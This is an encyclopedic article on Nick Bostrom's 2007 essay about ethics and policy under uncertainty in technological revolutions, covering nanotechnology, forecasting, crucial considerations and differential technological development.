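# Bostrom's "Technological Revolutions: Ethics and Policy in the Dark"

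## The essay, its occasion and its question

*Technological Revolutions: Ethics and Policy in the Dark* (2007) is an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It discusses how people who cannot foresee a technology's effects should make moral and political choices about it when it could transform the world.

Bostrom had posed the question a year earlier in a précis, *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006). He asks what morality requires of someone who wants to act responsibly and has some part in what may become a technological revolution, whether as an inventor, a research funder, a regulator or just a voter. He also asks what morality permits without requiring, and what that person would have to find out before they could work out their duty. An inventor who wonders whether to help bring about something on the scale of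 printing lacks most of the relevant facts and may never get them, whereas one who wonders whether to lie to investors already has most of them.

Bostrom complains that applied ethicists have written at length about war, abortion, the environment, and doctors and their patients, but hardly at all about technological revolutions. Yet such revolutions can affect billions of people for hundreds or even thousands of years, and he thinks that arguably nothing else humans do has such wide consequences. A point he makes in a later paper (Bostrom 2009) may partly explain this gap. For most of history, technology changed so slowly that nobody could expect to see much of it change within a lifetime. People began to expect such change only a couple of centuries ago, and most moral traditions are much older than that.

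A technological revolution here means a dramatic change in society that a new technology brings about relatively quickly. This is close to the wording in LessWrong's *Technological Revolution*, an online forum's wiki entry that draws on Bostrom's essay. The definition is a bit loose. Farming counts as a technological revolution, but it took thousands of years to spread, which is quick only compared with the far longer time that humans had lived by hunting and gathering. The definition also suggests a single technology acting alone. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, in *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation*, point out that new technologies rarely arrive alone, and that the industrial revolution included new transport, communication, construction, mining and weapons as well as steam power in factories. People who speak of "the printing revolution" are naming one of several connected technologies,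 usually because it came early or because the others depended on it.

### Four revolutions

Bostrom opens the précis with four cases and draws no moral from any of them, though his reasons for choosing them are fairly clear.

Some eleven thousand years ago, people around Mesopotamia took up agriculture. The population grew rapidly, but nutrition and quality of life got worse, at least at first. Much later, the denser populations led to far faster cultural and technological development. Whether an ethicist among the first farmers thought farming was a good idea would have depended on how far ahead she could look. She would have seen that her neighbours ate worse than their grandparents had, but she would have had no way of knowing that farming would also lead to cities and writing.

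In 1448, by Bostrom's dating, Johannes Gutenberg introduced movable-type printing to Europe, and printers began to mass-produce the Bible. The press became a major factor in the Renaissance, the Reformation and the scientific revolution, and helped spread literacy. A few hundred years later, Bostrom adds, people used an improved version of the same technology to print copies of *Mein Kampf*. An observer in Mainz could not have predicted either outcome by examining the machine. Its effects on religion, scholarship and politics depended on what people chose to print and what readers made of it.

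Bostrom traces the atomic bomb back to the science behind it. Over the first three decades of the twentieth century, physicists worked out the structure of the atom and the laws of quantum mechanics. They were not trying to build a weapon, but their results laid the foundation for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build a bomb before Hitler could. Once a weapon looked possible, rivalry drove the work. A physicist with scruples in 1942 could refuse to take part, but he had to consider that somebody worse might finish first.

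The last case starts with the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik 1 in 1957. The next year, the United States set up the military research agency now called DARPA to stay ahead of its enemies. In Bostrom's account, the agency then began work on a communication system that could survive a Soviet nuclear attack, and the result was ARPANET, which grew into the Internet. ARPANET's builders, though, mainly wanted to let research sites share computers, and the best-known design for a network that could survive a nuclear war came from Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation. The example still works, because in either version a response to a satellite led to something that nobody was aiming at in 1957. Writing in 2006, when people all over the world had been using the Internet for years, Bostrom says that its long-term consequences "remain to be seen".

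All four cases Bostrom picked are revolutions that we know took place. We can learn from them what it is like to be near the start of a revolution, but they don't help us tell a real one from a technology that merely attracts a lot of excitement. In 2006 nobody could say for certain which of the two nanotechnology was.

### Why nanotechnology

The word "nanotechnology" covered two different things. One was ordinary work on very small structures and particles, some of which were already in shops. Companies liked the prefix "nano" so much that they put it on products with no nanotechnology in them, according to *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, a sceptical article in The New Atlantis. The other was molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology that would build products with atomic precision. People who expected a change as large as the one agriculture brought usually had molecular manufacturing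 in mind.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler had done most to popularise the idea. He imagined tiny robots that would assemble molecular building blocks as a factory line does, and could build more robots like themselves. The idea is appealing because a machine that copies itself makes manufacturing capacity very cheap. In *Limits and Downsides*, the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, said that the technology could restore the environment, spread wealth and cure most illness, depending on how people used it. The institute thought that accidents looked manageable but that deliberate abuse was a far greater problem.

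Self-replication was also the source of the best-known fear, which the science writer Philip Ball explains in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*. Drexler's robots would consist mostly of diamond, which is pure carbon, so to copy themselves they would need carbon-rich material such as sugar, wood or people. A single rogue robot could process only a trivial amount of material, but after thirty rounds of doubling there would be about a billion robots.

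If a process like that ran without limit, it would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom counts both outcomes as existential disasters. A catastrophe that humanity survived would therefore qualify if people never recovered the ability to build a good future, but a terrible war from which the survivors fully recovered would not.

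Others worried more about states than about runaway machines. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper from the University of Maryland, compared self-replicating manufacturing with nuclear weapons, which had produced a strategic stalemate between the great powers. It argued that self-replicating manufacturing would have a quite different effect, with implications far beyond the "revolution in military affairs" that the Pentagon was planning for.

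Many people doubted that nanotechnology would bring a revolution, or at least a separate one. Tahan (2006), in *The Nanotechnology R(evolution)*, placed the field inside a larger technological revolution that began some two hundred years ago, and saw it as partly a continuation of existing trends and partly a renewed willingness to pay for fundamental research. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Social impacts of nanotechnology*, reported the more excited view that nanotechnology would matter as much as the transistor or the silicon chip, and concluded only that, if this is true, one should expect equally deep ethical issues. Bostrom's précis likewise addresses readers who believe that nanotechnology will eventually amount to a revolution, without arguing that they are right. Most of the rest of the essay would apply just as well to some other technology, which is probably why people still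 read it now that the excitement over "nano" has faded.

### ELSI research and the older view of science

By 2006 there was already an established way to study such questions: ELSI research, which examines the ethical, legal and social implications of a new technology, ideally before it spreads. The best-known programme grew up around the Human Genome Project, and similar efforts followed for computing, brain science and nanotechnology. Sparrow thought a full evaluation of nanotechnology would have to cover at least health and safety, the environment, law and regulation, social consequences, science policy, and broader "philosophical" issues.

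David Rejeski, who directed the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, made the case for starting early. He wrote in a preface that the nanotechnology revolution was still beginning and that there was still time for an open public discussion of its consequences, intended and unintended. Nigel Cameron and Ellen Mitchell, who edited *Nanoscale* (2007), the volume containing Bostrom's essay, went further by calling one of its four parts "The NELSI Imperative", where the N stands for nano.

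Bostrom was less sure. He asked whether ELSI research would produce any important findings, whether it would have any significant effect on policy, regulation, research priorities or public attitudes, and whether any such effect would be for the better or for the worse. In the précis, he answered that it was too early to tell. Enthusiasts tend to skip the last question, but more ethical study of a technology may not always help, because a regulation based on a confident but mistaken forecast may do more damage than no regulation.

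The record of the genome programme did not settle the matter. According to Bioethics Today's *Nanoethics*, bioethics would probably not exist in its present form without ELSI money, which built strong university programmes in the 1990s. The money also paid for studies that could have embarrassed the genome project, such as those on mapping the genes of indigenous peoples and on the search for genes behind "criminal tendencies". Critics replied that the grants had made mercenaries of philosophers and social scientists. Both sides were arguing about how ELSI funding had affected its recipients, whereas Bostrom questions whether it benefited everyone else. The growth of bioethics is weak evidence that genetic policy improved.

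*Forecasting Ethics and the Ethics of Forecasting* raises a more radical objection, that nobody has a duty to look ahead in this way. It argues, roughly, that we cannot know the eventual outcomes of present social and technological change, and we cannot have an obligation to do what we cannot do. So we have no obligation to anticipate those outcomes, and people who make sweeping claims about the future have no reasonable warrant for them. It seems right that if long-range forecasting is impossible, no inventor is to blame for failing at it. But Bostrom's inventor still has to decide whether to continue the work. Accepting the argument would not help her decide, since having no duty to foresee outcomes does not make all her options equally good.

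In the second part of the essay, Bostrom contrasts ELSI research with an older attitude. According to LessWrong's summary, people since the Enlightenment had thought that science and technological development required freedom from society's judgement and from ethical evaluation. This view has a decent rationale, since inquirers who need approval for their conclusions before they reach them will tend to reach the approved ones. Later, as the harms of some technologies became plain, many theorists grew uneasy with this freedom and called for ethical analysis of technological development. Bioethics, computer ethics, neuroethics and nanoethics grew out of that demand.

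The older view is more convincing for findings than for devices. Society has no business vetting the discovery that the atom has a nucleus, though it plainly has some legitimate interest in whether anyone builds a bomb. But the physics led to the bomb, which did not yet exist when a moral judgement might have changed the course of the research.

### Publication, difficulties and plan

The précis came out in May 2006 in the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions*. In 2007 Bostrom published a related chapter, *Technological revolutions and the problem of prediction*, in the collection *Nanoethics* (pages 101 to 118). The full essay followed at the end of August 2007 in Wiley's *Nanoscale* (pages 129 to 152). The philosophy archive PhilArchive lists the essay and the *Nanoethics* chapter as versions of the same work.

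In the abstract Bostrom names three difficulties for anyone who tries to assess a technological revolution near its beginning:

1. Its long-term effects are unpredictable.
2. Human agency plays a "problematic role" in bringing it about.
3. It changes culture, and perhaps even human nature, as well as the material conditions of life.

The story of the first farmers shows why technological revolutions are hard to predict. They also raise a less familiar problem about agency. Ethics usually starts from a person who chooses between actions and is responsible for the results. But in a technological revolution, thousands of people contribute, many of them would be replaced if they stopped, and a push in one direction may have effects in another. In the précis, Bostrom hopes that looking at past revolutions would make us humbler about whether individuals or groups can exert a "predictable positive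 influence" at all.

The difficulty about culture and human nature is more fundamental because it affects the standard we judge by. Suppose a regulator adds up what people today would gain and lose from a technology, by their own standards. If the technology changes what people want, their descendants may judge the same outcome quite differently, and it is not obvious whose judgment should count.

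LessWrong adds that the power to rewrite human nature directly is new, since earlier revolutions changed our relation to the natural world but not things like mortality, memory and mood. That is a little too strong, because dairy farming favoured people who could digest milk as adults and so changed human bodies over many generations. Making such changes on purpose and within a lifetime would be new. Bostrom qualifies the claim with "perhaps", which seems about right.

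The essay has six parts. After an introduction, Bostrom discusses ELSI research and public concern about science, and then unpredictability. The fourth part covers strategy in science and technology policy, including differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Bostrom asks in the fifth part whether people debating a technology should agree to exclude some considerations, and in the sixth whether they should include more.

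## Why the effects of a technological revolution are hard to predict

Bostrom uses a comparison with the past to argue that we cannot foresee the long-term effects of a technological revolution. In *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* he proposes imagining that somebody at the start of an earlier revolution, knowing only what people knew then, had used the moral principles and impact assessments that people now apply to nanotechnology. We can then compare that person's assessment with what happened. If the assessor would have missed most of what mattered, and we have no special reason to think ourselves better placed, we are probably missing a good deal too.

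Bostrom thinks an assessor might overlook a new technology's effects on culture, on geopolitical strategy and the balance of power, on people's preferences, and on the size and composition of the population. An assessor might also overlook the further technologies it makes possible, which he thinks are perhaps the most important effect. He does not apply this list to any particular revolution. Agriculture is a good test case because it is the oldest of his examples and we know roughly how it turned out.

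### Agriculture, assessed in advance

Suppose a village in Mesopotamia asks a careful adviser whether to take up farming. She can see that farmers eat worse than hunters, so she would probably advise against farming and expect most people to give it up.

The adviser might have guessed that settled families would have more children, but she would hardly have guessed that the population would grow fortyfold by the year 1. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) estimates that about 5 million people were alive ten thousand years ago, when humans lived as hunter-gatherers. There were 200 million by the year 1, a billion by 1835 and 6.6 billion when he wrote. As Bostrom explains in discussing Malthus, average income can rise in the long run only if the economy grows faster than the population. For most of the history of farming it did not, so the enormous increase in food production mostly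 fed extra people who were no better off.

She was wrong about whether farming would last because she ignored the balance of power. A village of underfed farmers can outnumber a band of well-fed hunters and drive them off the best land, so a group that refused to farm risked losing its territory to one that did. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, counts the rise of agriculture among the great changes that competitive pressure brought about and nobody chose. If that is right, whether farming was good for farmers had little influence on whether it spread.

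Settled life also changed culture by introducing property, inheritance, social rank and eventually officials who kept written accounts. Bostrom quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who observes that the papyri and cuneiform tablets of the first stratified societies record dreams of dynastic triumph and ruin but contain no hint that the material conditions of the masses, or even of the rulers, might change. The people who wrote these texts lived thousands of years into the agricultural revolution, yet they seem to have lacked the idea of material change, which they would have needed to forecast the rest of it.

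Preferences changed too. People who grew up on farms wanted land and full granaries, so a forecaster who assumed that they would want what hunters wanted would have mispredicted their behaviour. But people in practically every known society have wanted food, status and children who survive, so *Forecasting Ethics and the Ethics of Forecasting* seems to go too far in treating the values and choices of future generations as essentially unknowable.

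The adviser's worst omission would have been the technologies that farming made possible, including the plough, irrigation and, through the rise of cities, writing and mathematics. Each had its own effects on culture, power, preferences and population, and each led to further inventions. To forecast the long-term effects of farming, she would have had to forecast the effects of the plough, then the effects of what the plough made possible, and so on. She could not have done this in any detail without knowing how the later inventions worked, and to know that, she would have had to come close to inventing them herself.

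Errors compound when a forecaster predicts a chain of developments. If the chain has ten independent links and she has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each, her chance of being right about all of them is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Later links may also arrive faster than earlier ones. Bostrom notes that the agricultural transition and the Industrial Revolution each drastically cut the time the world economy took to double.

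### How much the failures show

These difficulties are a good reason to be modest about predictions, but a much weaker reason to stop making them. Modern forecasters have writing, statistics, a good deal of physics and records of earlier revolutions. The adviser had none of these, and the only earlier revolution to learn from was perhaps language, which nobody had recorded.

Still, they have made some spectacular mistakes. Bostrom mentions Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*, which he says predicted economic collapse and mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s. (That describes Ehrlich's book better than *Limits to Growth*, whose main scenario put the collapse in the twenty-first century.) Ehrlich's population figures were decent. He went wrong largely because he underestimated how much new crop varieties and fertiliser would raise harvests, which is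 the same kind of mistake the adviser made.

Crow and Sarewitz conclude that predictability is "irrelevant" to preparing for the future. They say a society needs a base of knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and healthy institutions that can adapt in time. Bostrom replies that all of these depend on prediction. Experience helps only if its lessons will still apply, attention to the present helps only if we can infer something from it about what comes next, and somebody has to predict which institutions will prove resilient. He is right, though the predictions can be fairly imprecise. A city that adopts an earthquake code relies on a prediction that earthquakes will happen, but it doesn't need to know when.

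Bostrom himself thinks there is a "vast gulf" between knowing exactly what will happen and having no clue, and that we are somewhere in between. If we can rule out even one scenario, or show that one set of probabilities is less reasonable than another, the future is predictable to some degree. He also denies that distant events are always harder to predict than near ones. We may not know where a traveller will be an hour into her journey, but we can be almost certain that she will have arrived after five hours. The 11 per cent figure applies only when a forecaster has to get every link right. If many routes lead to the same outcome, a forecaster can predict that outcome correctly even with the wrong route in mind.

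Bostrom had already taken this view of artificial intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote that science-fiction writers were coming up against "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which machines would be more intelligent than people. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes Bostrom's reply that he was "not at all sure" that the unpredictability would hold. It also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who argue that we cannot predict the exact actions of an agent smarter than ourselves, but may be able to predict the consequences of running it by inspecting its design. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win.

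Uncertainty about a technology's effects is also greatest in the earliest stages of research and development, according to *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025). An assessor who waits will know more, but by then companies may have built factories and customers may depend on the product.

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's boldest claim about where technology is heading is the technological completion conjecture, which is that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease.

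Bostrom reasons that funding decisions affect when a capability arrives, but not whether it does. On this view, if funders ignore a promising line of research, scientists elsewhere will keep improving their instruments and understanding until someone reaches the same capability by an indirect route, or the neglected route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The history of agriculture offers some support, since people in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas seem to have started farming independently.

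If civilisation collapses for good or people permanently stop doing research, the conjecture implies nothing about which capabilities they will obtain. Even if research continues, Bostrom sees two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, for instance because of a permanent ban.

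If the conjecture is true, we can infer from it that a capability will arrive, but not when, who will have it first, or what they will do with it. Bostrom says that people may obtain a capability and never use it. The peoples of ancient Mesoamerica, for example, put wheels on small clay figures but, as far as archaeologists can tell, never built carts. He adds that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, laws, culture, individual choices and chance, which are often hard to predict.

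Bostrom recommends investigating which capabilities are possible through what Drexler calls "theoretical applied science", which uses simulation and established physical law to study systems that nobody can build yet. Someone in 2006 could have used such methods to argue that physics permits molecular manufacturing, but would still not have known whether it would arrive in 2030 or 2300, or whether a government or a company would have it first.

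The lack of a deadline also makes the conjecture hard to test, because a defender can always say that a missing capability is still to come. Bostrom calls it a conjecture and allows that someone might find the general idea plausible while looking for exceptions, which is probably as much confidence as the evidence supports.

### Considerations that reverse the conclusion

The adviser lacked facts about the future, and she would have given better advice with a better forecast. But *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a problem that can remain even when the forecast is good.

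Bostrom imagines someone walking through a forest with a map, a compass and a supply of water. She adjusts her bearing and works out how much water she can pour away to travel faster. Then she notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere. Correcting her bearing by a few degrees would not help, because all her careful work was for a direction she has no reason to take. The loose magnet is a crucial consideration, an idea or fact that would overturn a conclusion about what to do rather than merely adjust it.

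Crucial considerations can also come in a sequence, with each one reversing the last. Bostrom calls this a deliberation ladder, and one of his examples is whether to fund nanotechnology:

1. It could bring great benefits in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy, so we should fund it.
2. It could also lead to new weapons of mass destruction, so we should not.
3. Somebody will almost certainly develop it anyway, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it. So we should fund it.
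4. Responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave them less time to prepare for the dangers. So we should not add funding.
5. Nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts earlier will take longer to finish. So we should start one immediately, to get as much preparation time as possible.
6. Superintelligent machines or ubiquitous surveillance could reduce the dangers of nanotechnology if they came first. So we should oppose the funding.
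7. Opposition would antagonise scientists whose help we need, and a small group has little influence on national budgets anyway. So we should befriend the researchers and encourage them to add safeguards.

Bostrom sees no clear reason to think that the line of reasoning ends there, so anyone who has followed it this far has to wonder how much to trust their current conclusion.

Bostrom's ladder of considerations makes careful thought look more hopeless than it is. Several steps depend on facts that somebody could check, such as who is ahead and whether anyone is preparing. Each step also reverses the whole verdict, but a person who gave the considerations rough weights would often find that a new one only partly changed her view. She can't, however, weigh a consideration that nobody has thought of yet. That seems to be the main difficulty, and more research into the known steps will not remove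 it.

Bostrom offers several explanations for why such reversals are so common when people think about the very long-term future. One is that we have had little feedback on our attempts to shape it. Billions of people have tried to have a healthy family and a decent career, and we have learned from the results, but nobody has had comparable practice at improving the next million years. Technological revolutions present a similar problem, because there have been few of them, each was unlike the others, and many of the results appeared long after the people who made the early decisions had died.

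### Forecasts about AI

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) raise related doubts in the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or surpass humans across a range of tasks. They divide participants into transformationalists, who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who do not. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Fisher and Severini place Bostrom among the weak ones because he made his forecast conditional on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible.

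Fisher and Severini's main objection is that people present these forecasts as technical findings when they depend on non-technical assumptions. Anyone with a view about AGI has to assume something about whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead it makes sense to forecast, and whether technological growth will accelerate, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini do not think science can prove an answer to any of these questions.

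Extrapolating from past trends can produce bad forecasts. In the early twentieth century the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, prefers S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent. In the United States it is now around 92 per cent and still rising. One reason for such errors is that the early part of an S-curve is almost exactly exponential, so a forecaster with only early data can fit either curve, and the two imply completely different futures.

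Bostrom tried to avoid this problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) by relying on surveys of experts. But people who already take AGI seriously are more likely to answer a survey about it. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran, and that the response rate in the more recent survey was 31 per cent.

They also worry that the forecast may help bring about what it predicts. A company or government that believes AGI is inevitable has a strong reason to get there first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. The completion conjecture could have the same effect, since anyone convinced that somebody will build a dangerous technology has a reason to build it first. The adviser in Mesopotamia did not have this problem, because her forecast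 would not have led a rival village to plant more grain.

Fisher and Severini ask too much of the transformationalists when they say that the case for AGI requires technology to keep progressing exponentially. Agriculture transformed the human condition even though technology was changing too slowly for anyone to notice. A forecaster also doesn't always have to decide what counts as real intelligence. If a machine does the work of a scientist, most of the economic and military effects will follow whether or not philosophers agree that it thinks.

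William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), are much more willing to forecast. They expect that AI able to do the work of human researchers would produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 all arriving within ten years of 1925. In that scenario, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

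Even someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the century's challenges would have missed many of them. So MacAskill and Moorhouse list the problems they can think of, including AI takeover, new weapons and the moral status of digital minds, and add an entry for "unknown unknowns". They accept that most of the relevant technologies may be ones nobody has imagined. They also expect conceptual breakthroughs that could overturn our thinking about everything else on the list, and cite Bostrom's 2007 essay for its discussion of crucial considerations.

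"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" recommends preparing for developments that nobody can list by taking general measures that improve decisions in many areas, and specific ones that look good across many possible futures. For example, developers could build AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, and governments could let civil servants use the best models. People could also agree in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Bostrom similarly suggested at the end of his précis that thinking about past revolutions might lead us to pay more attention to how institutions process information and make decisions.

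Some of their proposals could still turn out to be mistakes of the kind Bostrom describes. For example, they propose starting the explosion sooner, so that the same amount of change is spread over a longer period and is slower at its peak. This argument closely resembles the fifth step of the nanotechnology ladder, and a consideration nobody has raised yet could reverse it just as easily.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast also makes it harder to rely on adaptation, which Crow and Sarewitz recommend. Institutions usually learn by trial and error, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would be too slow in an intelligence explosion. They quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis and believed that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". A society would therefore have to predict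 how fast the changes will come to know whether it has time to wait and adapt.

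## Influencing which technologies arrive first

If research continues and every important capability eventually arrives, as the completion conjecture implies, then opposing a dangerous technology can look like a waste of time. People who want to build one often argue along these lines:

1. The technology is possible and useful, so somebody will develop it.
2. Opposing it therefore won't prevent it.
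3. So there is no point in opposing it.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, accepted something close to the first step, at least for technologies with large commercial potential. Because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, a ban is very hard to enforce on anything people can make without rare materials or large factories. Some bans, such as those on ozone-destroying chemicals, work well enough even if a few illegal factories break them, but a single group that releases a self-replicating nanobot might destroy the biosphere.

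But the third step doesn't follow from the second. Opponents who can't prevent a technology may still affect when it arrives, who gets it first and what else exists by then. The physicists who raced Hitler to the atomic bomb cared who got it first, even though either side could eventually have built one.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom notes that scientists use the argument selectively. They say cutting their funding is futile because researchers elsewhere will do the work anyway, but they almost never turn down an increase for the same reason. Presumably they think money affects when and where the work gets done, and they are right, which is enough to defeat the argument.

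The first step is also weaker than it looks. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), compares bans to the locks on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He thinks public opposition has probably stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to pursue. He answers the objection that those technologies must then have lacked commercial potential by arguing that commercial potential depends partly on public sentiment. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Still, China and Russia have kept building experimental reactors, so the nuclear case is better evidence that opposition can delay a technology than that it can prevent one.

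### Slowing the danger and speeding up the defence

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002 as an option when a ban would fail. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had offensive capabilities, because it is extremely hard to stop a technology from spreading once many people share it. For biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered a development neutral for security if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless a responsible country makes it and gains an advantage over its potential enemies.

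The principle was five years old when Bostrom included it in the 2007 essay. Nielsen also traces the term to the 2002 paper. The principle does not seem to have been the essay's main idea, since Bostrom leaves it out of the abstract and doesn't name it in *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* either.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had already proposed something more drastic. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), an essay in Wired, he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could give individuals or small groups destructive power that used to require a state. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and no longer pursuing some kinds of knowledge. One of his precedents was biological weapons, which the United States renounced in 1969 and most countries later banned by treaty. The precedent is awkward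 because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

Bostrom knew of Joy's proposal, since *Existential Risks* cites the controversy over the Wired article and thanks Joy for discussions. They disagree less than it may seem. Bostrom imagines that a laboratory has just built a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler and that dangerous replicators will be much easier to make than defences against them. He thinks states should then limit the use of assemblers and monitor everyone who has one. If a country still refused to join after every effort to persuade it, he would allow the others to use force, even if that country had attacked nobody. The main difference is that Joy wants people to give up the research, while Bostrom wants to hold the danger back until a defence is ready. If nobody ever finds a defence, Bostrom's temporary limits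 would have to last as long as Joy's.

### A worked example

An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose a dangerous technology carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until someone builds a defence that removes the danger completely. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in any one year is 0.98, so if the defence arrives *n* years after the technology, the chance of a catastrophe in the meantime is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

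| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Gap | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 years | 18% |
| Delay only the danger | Year 15 | Year 20 | 5 years | 10% |
| Speed up only the defence | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 years | 10% |
| Delay both equally | Year 15 | Year 25 | 10 years | 18% |
| Delay the danger, which also delays the defence a little | Year 15 | Year 23 | 8 years | 15% |

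A general slowdown delays the danger by five years but leaves the chance of catastrophe at 18 per cent. A policy can reduce that chance only by shortening the gap.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a risk of this sort a state risk, because it grows the longer we stay in a particular state. The risk of an asteroid strike is another. A step risk comes with making a particular transition. Before the first atomic test in 1945, for instance, physicists worked out whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Waiting until 1950 would have made the test safer only if the physicists had used the extra years to check their calculations.

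State risks are a reason to hurry towards safety and step risks are a reason to prepare before moving, so the advice conflicts when a technology involves both. Bostrom faced this conflict in 2002, before he had these terms for it. He wanted superintelligence to come early because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between nanoreplicators and the defences against them. Superintelligence had its own dangers, but humanity would have to face those "at some point no matter what". Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

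Nielsen points out that this argument now looks strange, because it counts building superintelligence as differential technological development on the grounds that it reduces the risk from nanotechnology. He also thinks the argument may be wrong on its own terms, since superintelligence could help people who build replicators more than people who defend against them. In 2014 Bostrom still preferred to have superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, but he put much more weight on having time to learn how to control superintelligence. This is consistent with his having come to see the step risk as larger.

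### Objections to the principle

One serious difficulty is that dangers and defences often depend on the same research. Learning how a virus evades the immune system helps people design vaccines, but may also help someone make a weapon. In the last row of the table, delaying the danger by five years delays the defence by seven, so the gap grows to twelve years and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 22 per cent, which is worse than doing nothing. The best reply is that research on the danger and research on the defence usually separate at some point. A government can pay for vaccine trials and factories without paying anyone to make a virus easier to spread. This reply is less convincing when the same system is both the danger and the defence, as may be true of advanced AI.

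Nielsen also objects that well-informed people can't agree on which technologies are defensive. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which looks defensive, would make the United States more willing to strike first. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack threatens another country with devastation, but it is meant to stop anyone from using nuclear weapons. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who gives it only to his own side. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, though he added in a note that citizens should be able to watch the agencies that watch them. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

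Nielsen suspects that people's opinions about what is defensive follow their current fears. In 2002 more people were worrying publicly about nanotechnology than about superintelligence, and by 2024 the reverse was true. This matters more because funders increasingly use labels like "defensive" to decide what to support. Forecasts of a technology's effects may be so poor that it is better to wait and respond to problems as they become imminent.

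Nielsen is drawn to that conclusion but doesn't quite accept it. Some cases are clear, such as aircraft safety and flame-retardant building materials, and he recommends that independent people with different backgrounds regularly re-evaluate the others. A funder who refuses to sort technologies also still has to spend the money on something. She only needs to be right more often than chance and to avoid the worst mistakes. That is a lower standard than the objection implies, although nobody has shown that funders meet it for technologies that are decades away.

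Rivals may also fail to cooperate. Bostrom asked in 2002 whether anyone would be much safer if most countries banned a destructive form of nanotechnology and some less scrupulous ones went ahead. He thought that strategic bargaining might make it impossible to pay all the holdouts to sign a treaty, even if every country would be better off with one.

But a country that speeds up a defence doesn't need its rivals' permission, and if it shares a vaccine it can protect their citizens too. Slowing a dangerous technology alone is harder, though sometimes possible. Nielsen's example is ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the advanced machines that print computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks replicating its technology might take well over a decade. Not many technologies depend on a single supplier, so this reply applies only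 to some cases.

Nielsen also finds that the whole approach assumes the cure for technology is more technology. Even developments that favour neither attack nor defence give more power to the people who understand and control them. Supporters of differential technological development may therefore have more in common than they realise with people who want unimpeded progress.

### Later versions of the idea

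Bostrom returned to the principle in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he explains why developing technologies in the right order might not be enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If nuclear weapons had needed only household materials, for example, any angry person could have destroyed a city.

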